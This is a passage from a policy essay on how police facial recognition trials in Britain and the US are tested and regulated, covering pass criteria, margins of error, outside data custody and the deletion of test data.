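But the advice conflicts with the aim of collecting less data. If 40 forces buy the same product, each has a reason to assemble its own test set, with ethnicity and sex labels that some of them do not currently record. A good national test would not remove that reason, because under the guidance forces are still expected to test locally.

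Forces could reduce the conflict by using local tests only to look for large failures. Suppose 50 volunteers walk past a force's cameras and the system recognises about half of them. Counting each person once, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. That is far too wide to compare ethnic groups, but easily narrow enough to show that the system is not achieving the 89% measured in the laboratory. Measuring rare false matches and differences between groups requires many more people, so a shared test could do that. The guidance requires local data but doesn't say how much, so this approach seems compatible with it.

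The College also advises trying a tool with a few users in real conditions, as long as its output does not affect the public. This resembles Article 60's rule on negative effects, and by this standard the Croydon and London station pilots were police operations rather than tests. The force has to lock the software before each round so that it cannot change during the test. Its ethics body then examines the results, and the chief constable signs off any decision to deploy. A force can ask a College panel for advice on its testing plans, but nobody outside the force has to approve them. The guidance calls for a data protection impact assessment but sets no deadline for deleting test data.

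The government consulted on a facial recognition law in December 2025. In June 2026, digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of the "minimum, necessary" human rights protections they wanted, Computer Weekly reported. The government published its response to the consultation, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), on 4 November. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the planned Police Reform Bill would cover police use and some safeguarding uses in England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards. Until then, a British trial is subject to the general law that applied in *Bridges*. If the new law covers only routine use, police forces will have an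 incentive to call deployments pilots.

### The American federal rule and Mobile Fortify

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21. It requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, in a way that reflects the results they expect in real use, and to complete an impact assessment. An agency that can't inspect a company's model may test it by sending queries and observing the answers. The memorandum does not bind state and local police, who do most American policing, or cover national security systems. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously obstruct critical work, and can exempt small, short pilots.

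Mobile Fortify shows how little such a rule may achieve on its own. Immigration officers use this phone app to photograph people and search for their faces in government databases. The Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory listed the app as high-impact and in use since May 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of the two agencies using it, had not finished its impact assessment or its plans for monitoring the app. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to document their compliance, so officers could use the app on the public for nearly a year before the deadline.

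According to a department document obtained by the news site 404 Media, people could not refuse the scan and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years. An assessment finished after deployment could lead the agency to change or withdraw the app, but it could not undo searches already made or the stops that followed them.

### What each safeguard can do

Six safeguards come up repeatedly in these rules and in proposals for better ones. Each deals with only part of the problem:

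| Safeguard | Question it helps to answer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria fixed in advance | What remains: whether the police may carry on | The pass mark is too easy, or failing has no consequence |
| An outside body holds the data | Whether the police can use the data | The body must hand the data over on request, or depends on the police for money |
| A ban on enforcement use | Whether officers act on the output, and whether they can use the data later | An exception for serious crime widens, or officers use a result as an unrecorded tip |
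| An end date | What remains | The police extend the trial, or end it and keep the cameras |
| Verified deletion | What data the test keeps, and what remains | Copies survive in backups, logs or a company's systems |
| Published failures | None directly, but outsiders can check the other five | Publication comes too late, or reports only the most flattering figure |

None of the six rules reduces the number of people a test records without their consent. Only the test's design can do that, for example by using volunteers or a closed street.

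The criteria for passing a test need to limit the number of attempts and require the police force to report all of them. Suppose a force decides that its cameras must recognise at least 80 of 100 volunteers. A system with a true recognition rate of 89% would almost certainly pass, and one with a rate of 70% would pass about 2% of the time. But if the force could repeat the test with new volunteers, the weaker system would have about an 8% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The criteria should also cover false alerts, because a system that matched every face to someone could otherwise do well.

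Giving the data to an outside body works only if that body can refuse police requests for it. A contract should require the body to return error rates and never face images. The law should require this too, because a court order could override a contract.

The ban on enforcement use has the most serious drawback. If a test camera recognises a murder suspect, few officers would want to ignore the match, and the public might not want them to either. An emergency exception is defensible if an outside judge has to approve each use and the force publishes how often the exception is used. Without such limits, the police could use the test as an extra search tool. A force that wants to learn whether alerts lead to useful arrests should seek authority for a police operation instead of calling the deployment a test.

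Publishing failures helps other forces avoid a bad product and makes it harder for a force to repeat a test until the product passes. Article 60 requires developers to report the final outcome to the authority, but not to the public. Police chiefs learned of the Cognitec results more than a year before the public saw them, so a fixed publication date would help more than a general promise of openness.

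### Deleting the data or repeating the test

Testers cannot easily prove that they have deleted every copy of a file, but they can make deletion easier to check by listing every copy from the start, including templates, logs and backups. They can also encrypt the whole set with a key that an outside body holds. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted copy unreadable, even a forgotten one. Copies that someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere stay readable, so the outside body also needs a record of exports.

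Deleting test data immediately can harm the people that deletion is meant to protect. Someone stopped by police because of a false match may need the images to prove the error, and in the lawsuit over the German test, possible evidence must be kept until the case ends. The tester should store such records separately and use them only for the dispute.

The more general objection to deleting test data is that software changes. Corsight altered its algorithm after Essex Police paused deployments, so the earlier results no longer described the system in use. Deleting the data prevents testers from running the new version on the same people, which makes small changes much harder to detect.

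Suppose an update raises the recognition rate from 89% to 91%. If testers try the old version on 400 people and the new one on 400 others, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points, so they could easily miss the improvement. If they run both versions on the same 400 people, and the versions disagree about 4% of them, the margin is about two points. Getting the same margin with separate groups would take about 1,800 people in each.

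Testers have a strong reason to compare versions on the same faces, but they can do this by keeping the old software rather than the old faces. When an update arrives, they recruit new volunteers, run both versions on recordings of them, and delete the recordings once they have checked the results. To test a database search, they can draw a new random sample from the police archive. The new sample also excludes photographs that the police have deleted since the last test.

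Fresh data also reflect current cameras and picture quality, and companies can't gradually tune their software to a test set that changes each time. But using fresh data means paying to recruit people again, and the company must leave a working copy of each software version with the tester. A police force can require that copy in the purchase contract, though old software may eventually stop running on new equipment.

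Recordings of adult volunteers who agree to several years of reuse are a reasonable exception to deletion, as long as the volunteers can withdraw and their consent has an expiry date. Keeping these recordings saves money and lets testers investigate an odd result later. The exception doesn't cover passers-by recorded alongside the volunteers, because they didn't agree to any test.
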